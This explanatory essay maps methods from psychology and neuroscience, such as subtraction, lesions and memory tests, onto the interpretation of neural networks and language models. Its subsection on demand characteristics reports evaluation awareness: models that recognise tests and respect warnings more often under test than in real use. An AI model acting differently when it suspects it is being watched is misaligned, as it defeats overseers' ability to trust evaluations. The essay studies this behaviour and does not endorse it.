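# Lessons from cognitive psychology and neuroscience for interpreting artificial neural networks

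## What psychologists, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers each study

Cognitive psychology is the study of mental processes such as perception, attention, memory and reasoning, and cognitive neuroscience is the study of how brains carry them out. Researchers in both fields try to explain a system that nobody designed. Artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a similar problem. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections (the weights) come from training on data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it.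 Many of their methods have close counterparts in psychology and neuroscience, some borrowed deliberately and others developed independently.

### Behaviour, recordings and lesions

Psychologists infer mental processes such as remembering and deciding, which they cannot observe directly, by varying a stimulus under controlled conditions and recording the response and how long it takes. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders did this with response times in 1868. Suppose a person presses a key whenever a light comes on in one task, and in another presses the left key for a red light and the right key for a green one. Both tasks involve seeing a light and moving a finger, but the second also involves telling red from green and choosing a key. By Donders's method of subtraction, the extra time the second task takes is the duration of those additional steps. This assumes that adding a step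 leaves the other steps unchanged, and psychologists have since done much work to test such assumptions.

Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, argue that experimental psychology is strong because it tries to prove explanations wrong. Experimenters build sets of stimuli that differ in only one respect, so that rival explanations predict different results and some can be ruled out. They observe that machine-learning researchers sometimes use "experiment" in a weaker sense, to mean running a new model on a task to see how well it scores. A model could reach a high score in many ways, so the score alone doesn't show which one it used.

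Neuroscientists can examine the brain directly, but never all of it in detail at once. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells and found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain of a living person, but coarsely. In *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) estimate that a single 3-millimetre cube of the image covers around 630,000 neurons.

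Recordings show which brain activity accompanies a given stimulus or task. To learn whether that activity affects behaviour, researchers have to disturb it or study people who have lost brain tissue to a stroke or injury. Transcranial magnetic stimulation briefly disrupts a patch of human cortex with magnetic pulses. Researchers can also make lesions in animals or use optogenetics, which silences or excites chosen neurons with light. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) compares these techniques with their counterparts in network research and cautions that unmeasured factors can distort the results of brain experiments.

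### How a transformer language model works

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is trained to predict the next token and usually trained further to follow instructions. Modern language models share a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017.

A language model first splits text into tokens. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with 359, 71 and 66291, their numbers in a fixed vocabulary. The pieces need not mean anything. For each one, the model retrieves a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money.

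From here on the model keeps one running vector per token, and every later component adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and usually credit this way of describing transformers to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The components sit in a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer makes two additions. Rai and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

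$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h$ is the running vector, $a$ the contribution of the attention heads and $f$ the contribution of the feed-forward layer. (The formula omits some rescaling.) Because the update is a sum, a researcher can isolate what each component put in.

An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighted by how well they match. It works with three vectors, all of which it computes from the running vectors with matrices learned in training. The current token $i$ gets a query $q_i$. Each token $j$ up to and including the current one gets a key $k_j$, which the head compares with the query, and a value $v_j$, which holds what the head will copy. The output is a weighted average of the values:

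$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

$d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the fraction makes the weights positive and sum to one. A good match between query and key gives a large weight. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the word "bank" as an example. If "water", "mud" and "fish" appear shortly before it, attention heads can bring over information from those words, and the vector for "bank" shifts towards the meaning "riverbank".

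The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Each unit in the layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and passes the sum through a nonlinear function that suppresses low values. The layer then adds a combination of the results to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. People usually mean these units when they refer to a language model's "neurons". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that components in different layers and at different positions affect one another only through the residual stream, which matters to anyone who wants to record from a model.

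After the last layer, the model converts the final token's running vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The weights stay fixed throughout. Storrs and Kriegeskorte note that networks typically learn in a separate, earlier phase, whereas brains learn while they perceive. When the model repeats a name from earlier in a conversation, it gets the name from its context, which is the text it can use while producing its next token, without any change to its weights.

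Interpretability researchers use a few terms of their own. An activation is the number a unit produces for a given input, and corresponds loosely to a neuron's firing rate. A feature is a pattern of activation, in one unit or across many, that represents something identifiable in the input or output, such as the negative tone of a film review. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Activation patching means replacing an activation with one recorded on another input to test its effect on the output. He and colleagues describe this experiment as often technically infeasible in brains.

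### Marr's three levels of analysis

Researchers use response times, recordings and lesions to answer different kinds of questions. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of the difference in 1982, arguing that fully understanding an information-processing system requires answers at three levels. The everyday example is a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, a researcher states what problem the system solves and why. A cash register adds prices, and addition suits shopping partly because the total should not depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, the researcher describes how the system represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. The register might use decimal digits, adding from the rightmost column and carrying, or it might work in binary. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure,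 which could be cogs in an old register and silicon in a new one. The two registers solve the same problem, and may even follow the same procedure, using entirely different hardware.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) pair the problem level with computational modelling, the algorithm level with cognitive psychology, and the implementation level with neuroscience. They look for a language model's implementation in its weights and units, as most interpretability researchers do, rather than in the computer chips it runs on.

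Keller and Eisenmann observe that engineers understand a language model's hardware very well, that its program is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that its developers chose the training objective. These facts seem to cover Marr's three levels of analysis, but nobody can predict from them what a given model will be able to do. The matrix multiplications have the same form in a transformer that has learned arithmetic and in one that has not, so knowing that form doesn't reveal which algorithm a model has learned. Knowing the objective is not enough either. He et al. warn that a network may not do what its developers think they are training it to do, and cite image classifiers that learned to recognise textures when their developers intended them to recognise objects.

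### What an experimenter can do with a brain and with a model

In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who researches artificial neural networks, lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Storrs and Kriegeskorte had already made much the same case from a neuroscience perspective. The table combines their points.

| Task | With a brain | With a model whose weights are available |
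|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | A small share of the neurons, or coarse averages; noise and fatigue | Every activation, for millions of inputs, without noise |
| Mapping connections | At best a wiring diagram that lacks the strengths | Every connection and its exact weight |
| Altering a part | Lesions, magnetic pulses, optogenetics, within technical and ethical limits | Removal, change and restoration of any unit or weight |
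| Repeating a trial | A subject who may have tired, learned or changed | The same computation again |
| Sharing the subject | A different brain in every laboratory | Identical copies at almost no cost |
| Changing the learning history | Possible only in part | New training on different data |

Interpretability researchers benefit from being able to copy a network exactly, because others can then study the same units. Olah and his collaborators describe unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector, and researchers elsewhere can examine the same unit. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron cannot share it with other labs and will soon lose access to it.

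Psychologists test many people and generalise to others, on the assumption that human minds are built alike. Taylor and Taylor argue that this assumption does not hold across networks with different architectures, so a result from one network may not carry over to another. A network without built-in randomness also responds identically each time it is shown the same stimulus, so repeating a trial tells the experimenter nothing new. The experimenter can instead sample different stimuli to find out how that network would treat new ones of the same type. A language model's text does vary between runs when the program picks tokens at random, but a researcher with access to the model can read the probabilities directly.

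Still, full access to trained networks has not produced full understanding of them. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording wrote in 2019 (quoted by Taylor and Taylor) that they could inspect every weight and operation of a trained network, but that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how it works. Size is part of the reason. Taylor and Taylor estimated that fifty years would not be enough to read through the parameters of some practical image networks. But size cannot be the only reason. The worm *C. elegans* has a very small nervous system, and biologists have mapped all its neurons and connections, yet the map He and colleagues cite was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. In Marr's terms, a complete list of parts and connections describes the implementation but not the algorithm. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)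 still described an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

The companies behind many of the leading language models keep the weights and training data private, so outside researchers can do little more than send in text and study what comes back. Ku and colleagues compare this to the situation of psychologists before modern neuroscience. It makes behavioural methods more important in practice than they would be if every model were open.

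### How the borrowing began

Psychologists and network researchers were once often the same people. In the 1980s the connectionists modelled the mind with networks of simple units and studied the insides of the networks they built. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn to represent concepts across many units, some of which stand for recognisable properties of those concepts. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced how a small network's internal state changed as it processed a sentence word by word. Barez and colleagues count both among the forerunners of present-day interpretability. After deep learning took off in the 2010s, mostly the engineers who built networks explained them, and calls for outside help followed. Samuel Ritter and colleagues tested image networks in 2017 for the human tendency to classify new objects by shape, and coined the phrase "artificial cognition". Joel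 Leibo and colleagues rebuilt classic laboratory tasks for artificial agents in 2018, and in 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a science of "machine behaviour" modelled on the study of animals. In a 2020 paper, Taylor and Taylor invited psychologists to run experiments on networks.

Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience*, note that "interpretability" means different things to neuroscientists and AI researchers. A neuroscientist often studies a network as a model of the brain, and cares whether its parts correspond to anything biological. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a false answer does not need that correspondence. Taylor and Taylor ask psychologists to apply their methods to networks, but not their findings about people, because there is no reason to expect a network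 that nobody modelled on the human mind to behave like one. It is uncertain whether methods and findings can be separated so cleanly, since many of the methods were developed around assumptions about human subjects. Researchers still need to establish which methods support sound conclusions about networks, and how far the analogy between minds and models holds.

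## Behavioural experiments on models

To choose between rival explanations of a hidden process, an experimenter needs inputs for which those explanations predict different responses. For example, an image classifier that labels photographs of bananas correctly may rely on their curved outline or their yellow colour. Ordinary photographs can't separate the two explanations, because nearly every banana in them is both curved and yellow. The experimenter could instead test the classifier on pictures of a blue banana and a yellow ball. The pictures must match in size, background and lighting, because differences in these could also change the classifier's response.

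### Shape, colour and texture

An influential early example is *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Its question came from research on how children learn words. The philosopher W.V.O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit, and one example doesn't settle which. Children face this problem with every new word, and developmental psychologists proposed that biases help them rule out most of the possible meanings. One is the shape bias, which Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones described in 1988. People who learn a name for a new object tend to extend it to things of the same shape, rather than the same colour, texture or size.

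In the experiments with children and adults, a participant sees an object with a made-up name and then decides whether the name fits various other objects. Ritter and colleagues built an equivalent for an Inception network, which had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each trial used three pictures. The "probe" showed some object, the "shape match" showed an object of the same shape in another colour, and the "colour match" showed an object of the same colour in another shape. The researchers gave the two matches different labels. The probe then received the label of whichever match produced the more similar activations in the network's last layer. They defined the shape bias as

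$$B_s = \frac{\text{number of probes that received the shape match's label}}{\text{number of probes}}$$

so a network with no preference would score 0.5.

Linda Smith supplied photographs of objects from her laboratory's shape-bias experiments. They formed ten triples, each shown on five backgrounds. One of the researchers collected 30 more triples from Google Image Search in about two days. In one of these, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the shape match is a black tuning fork, and the colour match is a silver guitar capo. The network's shape-bias score was 0.68 on the laboratory photographs and 0.97 on the web images.

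Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All 15 reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their shape bias on the laboratory photographs varied, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The bias also rose and fell within a single network during training. The researchers call this strong variability, although on 50 triples a standard deviation of 0.05 amounts to only two or three pictures. The bias had no detectable relation to accuracy (the correlation was 0.15), so a developer could not use test scores to identify which networks relied most on shape. This could matter to someone building a fruit classifier, because colour is often a better guide to fruit than shape.

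The study compared shape with colour and did not vary texture separately. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared shape with texture. The researchers first used silhouettes and edge drawings, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture, and the networks did much worse on these than people did. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have failed simply because the drawings differed from their training images. The researchers therefore used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the texture of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, under instructions that favoured neither shape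 nor texture.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 31.2% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so networks of one family preferred shape to colour in one study and texture to shape in the other. These results are compatible, but "this network has a shape bias" was too broad a summary of the 2017 result, because an experiment can only rank explanations that predict different responses to its stimuli.

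Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet that gave each picture the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The network's share of shape answers rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images, not the architecture. All four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the percentages do not describe current image models.

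### Machine psychology and its safeguards

Language models can take many psychological tests directly, because the questions and answers are already text. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) reviewed early studies of this kind and set out rules for doing them well. Under these rules, each experiment needs a prediction of the form "if the model has construct X, it will show behaviour Y; otherwise it will show Z". A construct is the hidden ability or representation being tested, such as a grasp of other people's false beliefs. The experimenter then has to use control conditions to check whether anything other than X could produce Y, and ask whether a model could have X and still fail to show Y.

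Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, put this kind of inference in Bayesian terms, which apply to any system whatever it is made of. A researcher starts with some degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it according to how strongly each one predicted the data $D$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

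Suppose a model solves a famous logic puzzle. Under hypothesis $H_1$ it works the answer out, and under $H_2$ it reproduces an answer from its training data. Both hypotheses predict success on the published puzzle, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the researcher learns almost nothing from the result. Now suppose the researcher writes ten new puzzles of the same kind, and $H_1$ predicts a 90% chance of success on each while $H_2$ predicts 30%. If the model solves eight of the ten, the data favour $H_1$ by about 134 to 1. That figure assumes the ten results are independent, which they would not be if the puzzles were light rewordings of a single puzzle.

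The prior, the ratio on the far right, is harder to set for a model than for a person. Yax and Palminteri approach it through the model's "umwelt", biologists' term for the world as a particular animal perceives and acts on it. A language model receives text as numbered tokens rather than individual letters, so a spelling mistake that would be odd in a literate adult is weak evidence of a general failing. The umwelt also limits which tests make sense. Hagendorff and colleagues note that pupil measurements and motor-learning studies presuppose a body.

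Because a language model's choice of tokens can be random, a single transcript is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. Researchers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, or they can sample many answers and report the average.

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer considerably, even when randomness is turned off. Hagendorff and colleagues criticise studies that draw conclusions from a handful of prompts, and recommend using a battery of varied versions of each task. Some known distortions call for specific controls. For example, models can give too much weight to text near the end of the prompt, so experimenters should shuffle the answer options. In *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, Lin (2025) also recommends comparing a model trained only to predict text with the version trained further to follow instructions, because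 the further training can introduce its own biases.

Published test items are a particular problem because classic experiments and their correct answers are widely available online, and a model may have trained on them. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found in 2023 that GPT-3 made some of the same errors of judgement as people. Several later studies found that such errors had largely disappeared in newer models. Hagendorff and colleagues allow that the newer models may reason better or that the problems may have been in their training data. Researchers can help separate these explanations by keeping a test's structure while changing its characters, objects, numbers and order, or by generating new items by computer. The same precaution applies to the human memory tests that researchers now give to language models.

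Yax and Palminteri also discuss tasks that were not originally text, and converting these to text can change what they measure. In the Stroop test, a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. People are slow at this because they read the word automatically. If an experimenter tells a language model that the word "red" appears in blue ink, the description states the answer and removes the conflict between seeing and reading. A perfect score would therefore not show that the model resists interference better than people do.

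### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a person's underlying ability, and performance, what the person does with it on a given occasion. For example, people who can add make mistakes in sums, and fluent speakers produce ungrammatical sentences. Experimenters observe only performance. Hagendorff and colleagues apply the distinction to models, where a badly posed task can make a model seem more or less capable than it is.

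A task can hide a model's ability if it also makes other demands. Earlier language models often failed at reasoning problems until the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", which led them to write out intermediate steps. A multiple-choice format can also hide reasoning ability if it prompts a brief answer that cuts those steps short. But asking for steps is not always the fairer test. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) showed that step-by-step reasoning can lower models' scores on tasks where deliberation also makes people worse. Scoring methods can hide an ability too. If a model divides its probability between "sofa" and "couch", and the researcher counts only "sofa", a wrong answer may score higher even though the model favoured the right concept.

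A model can also do well on a task without having the ability the task is meant to measure. The simplest case is memorisation, but the items may also share a surface pattern that gives away the answer. For example, if most of the valid arguments in a logic test have believable conclusions, a model can score well by judging whether the conclusion is plausible. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested for this in 2022 by varying believability and validity separately. They found that language models, like people, reasoned more accurately about believable content than about unbelievable or abstract content, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

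When a model fails a test, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability until the researcher has tried other reasonable formats. If it passes, controls still need to rule out shortcuts before the result is more than weak evidence of the ability. Researchers tend to check a result more carefully when it contradicts their expectations.

### Demand characteristics and models that suspect a test

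Human participants often try to work out what a study is about. Some then behave as they think the experimenter wants, and a few do the opposite. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a study's purpose its demand characteristics. They try to limit the effect with cover stories and by keeping participants unaware of which condition they are in.

The counterpart in language models is evaluation awareness. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines it as the ability to recognise when a test is under way. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, and sometimes only its activations show the suspicion. More capable models tend to recognise tests more often, and cheema gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as a clear example.

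How often a model suspects it is being tested is a separate question from how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked suspicion of testing to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

Recognising a test may not make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison of test cases with similar cases from real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests. Part of the gap seems to come from what a model thinks the test is about. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests had some value for ranking models even where the absolute rates were inaccurate.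 A cover story is also harder to maintain with a model than with a student volunteer because, as OpenAI notes, environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

### Substitutes for reaction time

Donders drew conclusions from how long people took to respond. Response time is of little use for studying language models because it depends mostly on the computer that runs them. Researchers have instead tried measuring the layer at which an answer settles and the number of tokens a model writes before answering.

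Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied the layers. They used the logit lens, a technique that takes the running vector at an intermediate layer and converts it into token probabilities as if it were the final one. When people try to name the capital of Illinois, Chicago may come to mind before the correct answer, Springfield. For each layer $\ell$ the researchers computed

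$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{Springfield}) - \log p_\ell(\text{Chicago})$$

which is positive where the correct answer is ahead. The "time to decision" is the first layer from which it stays ahead to the end. A further measure, "change of mind", records how strongly the model favoured the tempting answer at some earlier layer before the correct one overtook it.

They applied these measures to 18 language models and two image models, on tasks including capitals, syllogisms and sorting animals into categories. In most of the language tasks, questions with a tempting wrong answer produced later decisions and larger changes of mind than questions without one, though the change-of-mind result did not hold for syllogisms or for a test of gender stereotypes. On the capitals task, results varied with model size. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting wrong city in all its layers, the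 mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured it in the middle layers and the correct city later, and the very large Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct city throughout.

Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people. For the capitals task, 56 participants typed their answers while the program logged every keystroke, including how often they pressed backspace. For the animal task, earlier researchers had tracked the path of the computer mouse as people decided whether a whale was a fish or a mammal. Measures taken across the layers often improved predictions of these human data beyond those from the model's final probabilities alone. But many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost none of the variation between items, and larger models were not consistently better predictors.

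However, layers run in a fixed sequence, and the model computes all of them for every token, even when the question is easy, so an early decision saves no work. The logit lens also applies the final conversion to vectors that the model would normally go on changing, so its readings may be wrong. Hu and colleagues checked some models with a lens trained to correct for this and got similar results. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which makes it partly a recording technique.

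Researchers can use token counts without such access, provided the developer reveals them. This measure applies to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) that the length of this text predicts human reaction times. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers gave people and models the same seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids, then timed the people in milliseconds and counted the models' tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token counts and human times averaged 0.57 within problem types and was 0.97 across them.

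The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on seven data points and almost any measure of difficulty would place simple sums at one end and grid puzzles at the other. The correlations within a type are more informative; one of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation*, found a similar relationship in three leading models, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the finding to inferring the best explanation for a set of facts. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which compared people and models on 50 made-up words, found no general correspondence, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer.

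Critics have questioned what the token count measures. Ivan Vankov's group pointed out that models can write lengthy reasoning for "2 + 2", and suggested that length reflects learned verbosity. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, responded with an experiment on two open models with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The correlations with human times hardly differed between settings, which they took as a sign that the match is stable. But the setting also hardly changed the number of tokens, and made practically no difference for arithmetic. By Hu and Wang's own stated criterion, a manipulation that fails to change the length of the reasoning provides little evidence about whether the match would survive such a change.

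Their other comparison is stronger and closer to Donders's method. They took pairs of arithmetic conditions that differed in one respect, such as whether the sum requires carrying, and tested whether models produced more tokens in the harder condition. They did in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern, which a general tendency to verbosity would not easily produce.

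Even so, token counts are not equivalent to response times. Reasoning text often contains errors or nonsense on the way to a correct answer, so the written steps may not match the steps of the computation. Training also determines how much a model writes. In an earlier study by Yueqing Hu and colleagues, smaller models learned to imitate the reasoning text of larger ones. They still wrote long chains of thought, but their token counts had an average correlation of 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

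### Different procedures, same answers

In a published reply to de Varda and colleagues, Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can have correlated behaviour without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues answered that they were not claiming a shared algorithm. In Marr's terms, their result concerns the problem being solved, since some problems take a lot of processing for any system that has to work through them. The same limit applies to Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, because predicting a choice accurately does not establish how the person arrived at it.

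A cash register that works in decimal and one that works in binary print the same total for every basket, so no experiment on totals can tell them apart. Timing might, if carrying takes extra time, because 8 + 2 requires a carry only in decimal and 3 + 1 requires one only in binary. The slower sum would then show which system the register uses. If every sum takes equally long, as every pass through a transformer's layers does, someone has to look inside the register. Ritter and colleagues recognised this limit in their own study. They had measured a shape bias without learning how the network's weights produced it, and they proposed ablating neurons to find out.

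## Human memory tests given to language models

Psychologists have run memory experiments for more than 140 years and have built competing mathematical models of the results. These models predict how many mistakes people will make and which ones. Researchers can run the same experiments on a language model and see which mathematical model's predictions match its errors. They first have to decide which kind of memory to test, because a language model has more than one.

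### Memory in the weights and in the context

A language model can name the capital of France because training adjusted its weights. If the conversation mentions that the lawyer is in the library, the model takes that fact from its context. As the model reads, its attention heads compute keys and values for each token, and the model stores these in the KV cache to use when it processes later tokens. Cache entries do not fade with time, so when a model names the wrong place for the lawyer, the right one is normally still in the cache and the model has failed to select it.

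The word "forgetting" is ambiguous for the same reason. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new data changes the network's weights and erodes what it learned earlier. In most human list-learning experiments, participants study new material and take a test minutes later. The closest equivalent for a model is a test on material in its context, and most of the experiments below use such tests.

Similar facts may also compete within the weights. In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 14,267 factual questions and counted how many closely similar facts surrounded each one. The model answered every question correctly when there were fewer than 50 of these neighbours, 26% of questions when there were 50 to 200, and 11% when there were more than 1,000. This is a correlation, and facts with many neighbours may also appear less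 often in training text.

Hybrid models have a further store because they combine attention with recurrent layers, which compress everything the model has read into a state of fixed size. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which such models read a passage, had one of the two stores deleted and were then asked a question. Two small models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up an item with only the attention cache, but never found it with only the recurrent state. By contrast, they obeyed an instruction to reply in a particular language in 70% and 79% of cases with only the recurrent state, and in about 1% with only the cache. In one example, a model with only the cache could name French as the language it was supposed to use, but still returned a greeting in English.

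Deleting a store puts a model in a condition absent from its training, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one passage with the recurrent state from another. In the same two models, at least 99% of answers had the content of the first passage and the language of the second. The researchers compare this split to the distinction between explicit memory, which people can report, and implicit memory, which affects their behavior.

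### Recall, recognition and perfect scores

In a recall test, participants produce the studied material themselves, while in a recognition test they judge whether a given item was in the study list. Digit span is a simple recall test where people repeat longer and longer strings of digits until they make a mistake.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on digit span and nine other memory tasks. The people recalled 6.88 digits on average, and every model recalled 20. The models also scored close to perfect on the other tasks, which included retelling a story and answering questions about a map, so there were hardly any errors to learn from.

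The researchers then tried to make the models forget as people do. Telling a model to imitate a person with limited memory had little effect on most tasks. Requiring it to compress what it had read into four short notes, and to answer only from those, brought its scores closer to human ones, but its mistakes still differed from people's. When people recalled a digit string wrongly, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models imitating a forgetful person. Those models often changed just one or two digits in the middle, while models with the four notes tended to leave off the end of the string.

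### Lists of people and places

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports seven classic memory experiments, run mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In four of them, the model was given a study list of made-up facts in the form "The <person> is in the <location>" and then answered questions such as "Is the lawyer in the library?" Half the questions matched studied facts, and the other half were foils that combined a person from one studied fact with a location from another. Because every word in a foil had appeared in the study list, the model could reject it only by remembering which person went with which place.

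The first experiment varied the length of the list from 32 to 40 facts. Accuracy fell as the list grew, with some fluctuation. Cao and colleagues count this as a similarity to people, but the human research they review suggests it is closer to a difference than a similarity. Longer lists reliably impair free recall, in which people list whatever they can remember. The model took a recognition test, and in people the effect of list length on recognition becomes small or disappears once experimenters control for attention and for the time between study and test.

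The list strength experiment tested whether strengthening one memory weakens the others. In people, this happens in free recall but not in recognition. Cao and colleagues repeated one fact either one or four extra times, and the model's accuracy on the remaining facts did not fall substantially. This agrees with the human recognition results, but repeating one fact in a list of 32 creates little competition, so repeating half the list would be a stronger test.

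In the next experiment, random strings replaced the people, the locations or both, so that "library" became "s3mc01m". People remember words better than nonsense, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.968. The drop may have been small because matching a string to an identical earlier string does not require knowing what it means.

To test for serial position effects, Cao and colleagues switched to lists of 12 words. People who recall a list tend to do best on the first and last words, a pattern that is usually weaker in recognition. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word at every position. The researchers list this as a difference from human memory, but perfect scores can't show whether position affects accuracy, so the experiment would need lists long enough to cause mistakes. The researchers also cite earlier reports that models make poorer use of information in the middle of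 long inputs.

### False memory for related words

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) test uses word lists that lead people to remember a word that was not on the list. A list might contain "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" but not "sleep", the word that connects them, which is called the critical lure. In the first experiment in *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995), people recalled the lure 40% of the time immediately after studying a list, without any prompt suggesting it.

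Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight of these lists, 120 words in all, followed by a recognition test of 48 words. The model recognised all the studied words, whether it took the test immediately or after arithmetic problems. Such problems stop people from rehearsing the list, but they only add text to a model's context, so the lack of an effect is unsurprising.

The model accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues call this highly consistent with the human effect, but it is similar only in direction and is much smaller. The model accepted, on average, less than one of the eight lures per test, and its rate was only about six percentage points above its rate for other unstudied words. People produced the missing word far more often, even though they had to come up with it themselves. Two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted no lures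 at all. The lists are also famous, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Memory systems that search by meaning do make the human error, and Ray Barman and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Such a system stores each word as a vector $x$ and accepts a test word if its score $f(x) = w \cdot x$ reaches some threshold $\tau$. Suppose the lure's vector $c$ is a weighted average of the studied words' vectors, $c = \sum_i a_i x_i$, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. Then

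$$f(c) = \sum_i a_i f(x_i) \ge \tau$$

whenever every studied word reaches the threshold. No threshold can accept all the studied words and reject the lure. Real lures are only approximately averages of their lists, but the approximation was close enough for the argument to apply to all 24 lures that the researchers checked. In their test, a database that searches by similarity accepted 58.3% of lures at a threshold where it accepted no unrelated words. Qwen2.5-7B, given the word lists in its context, accepted none.

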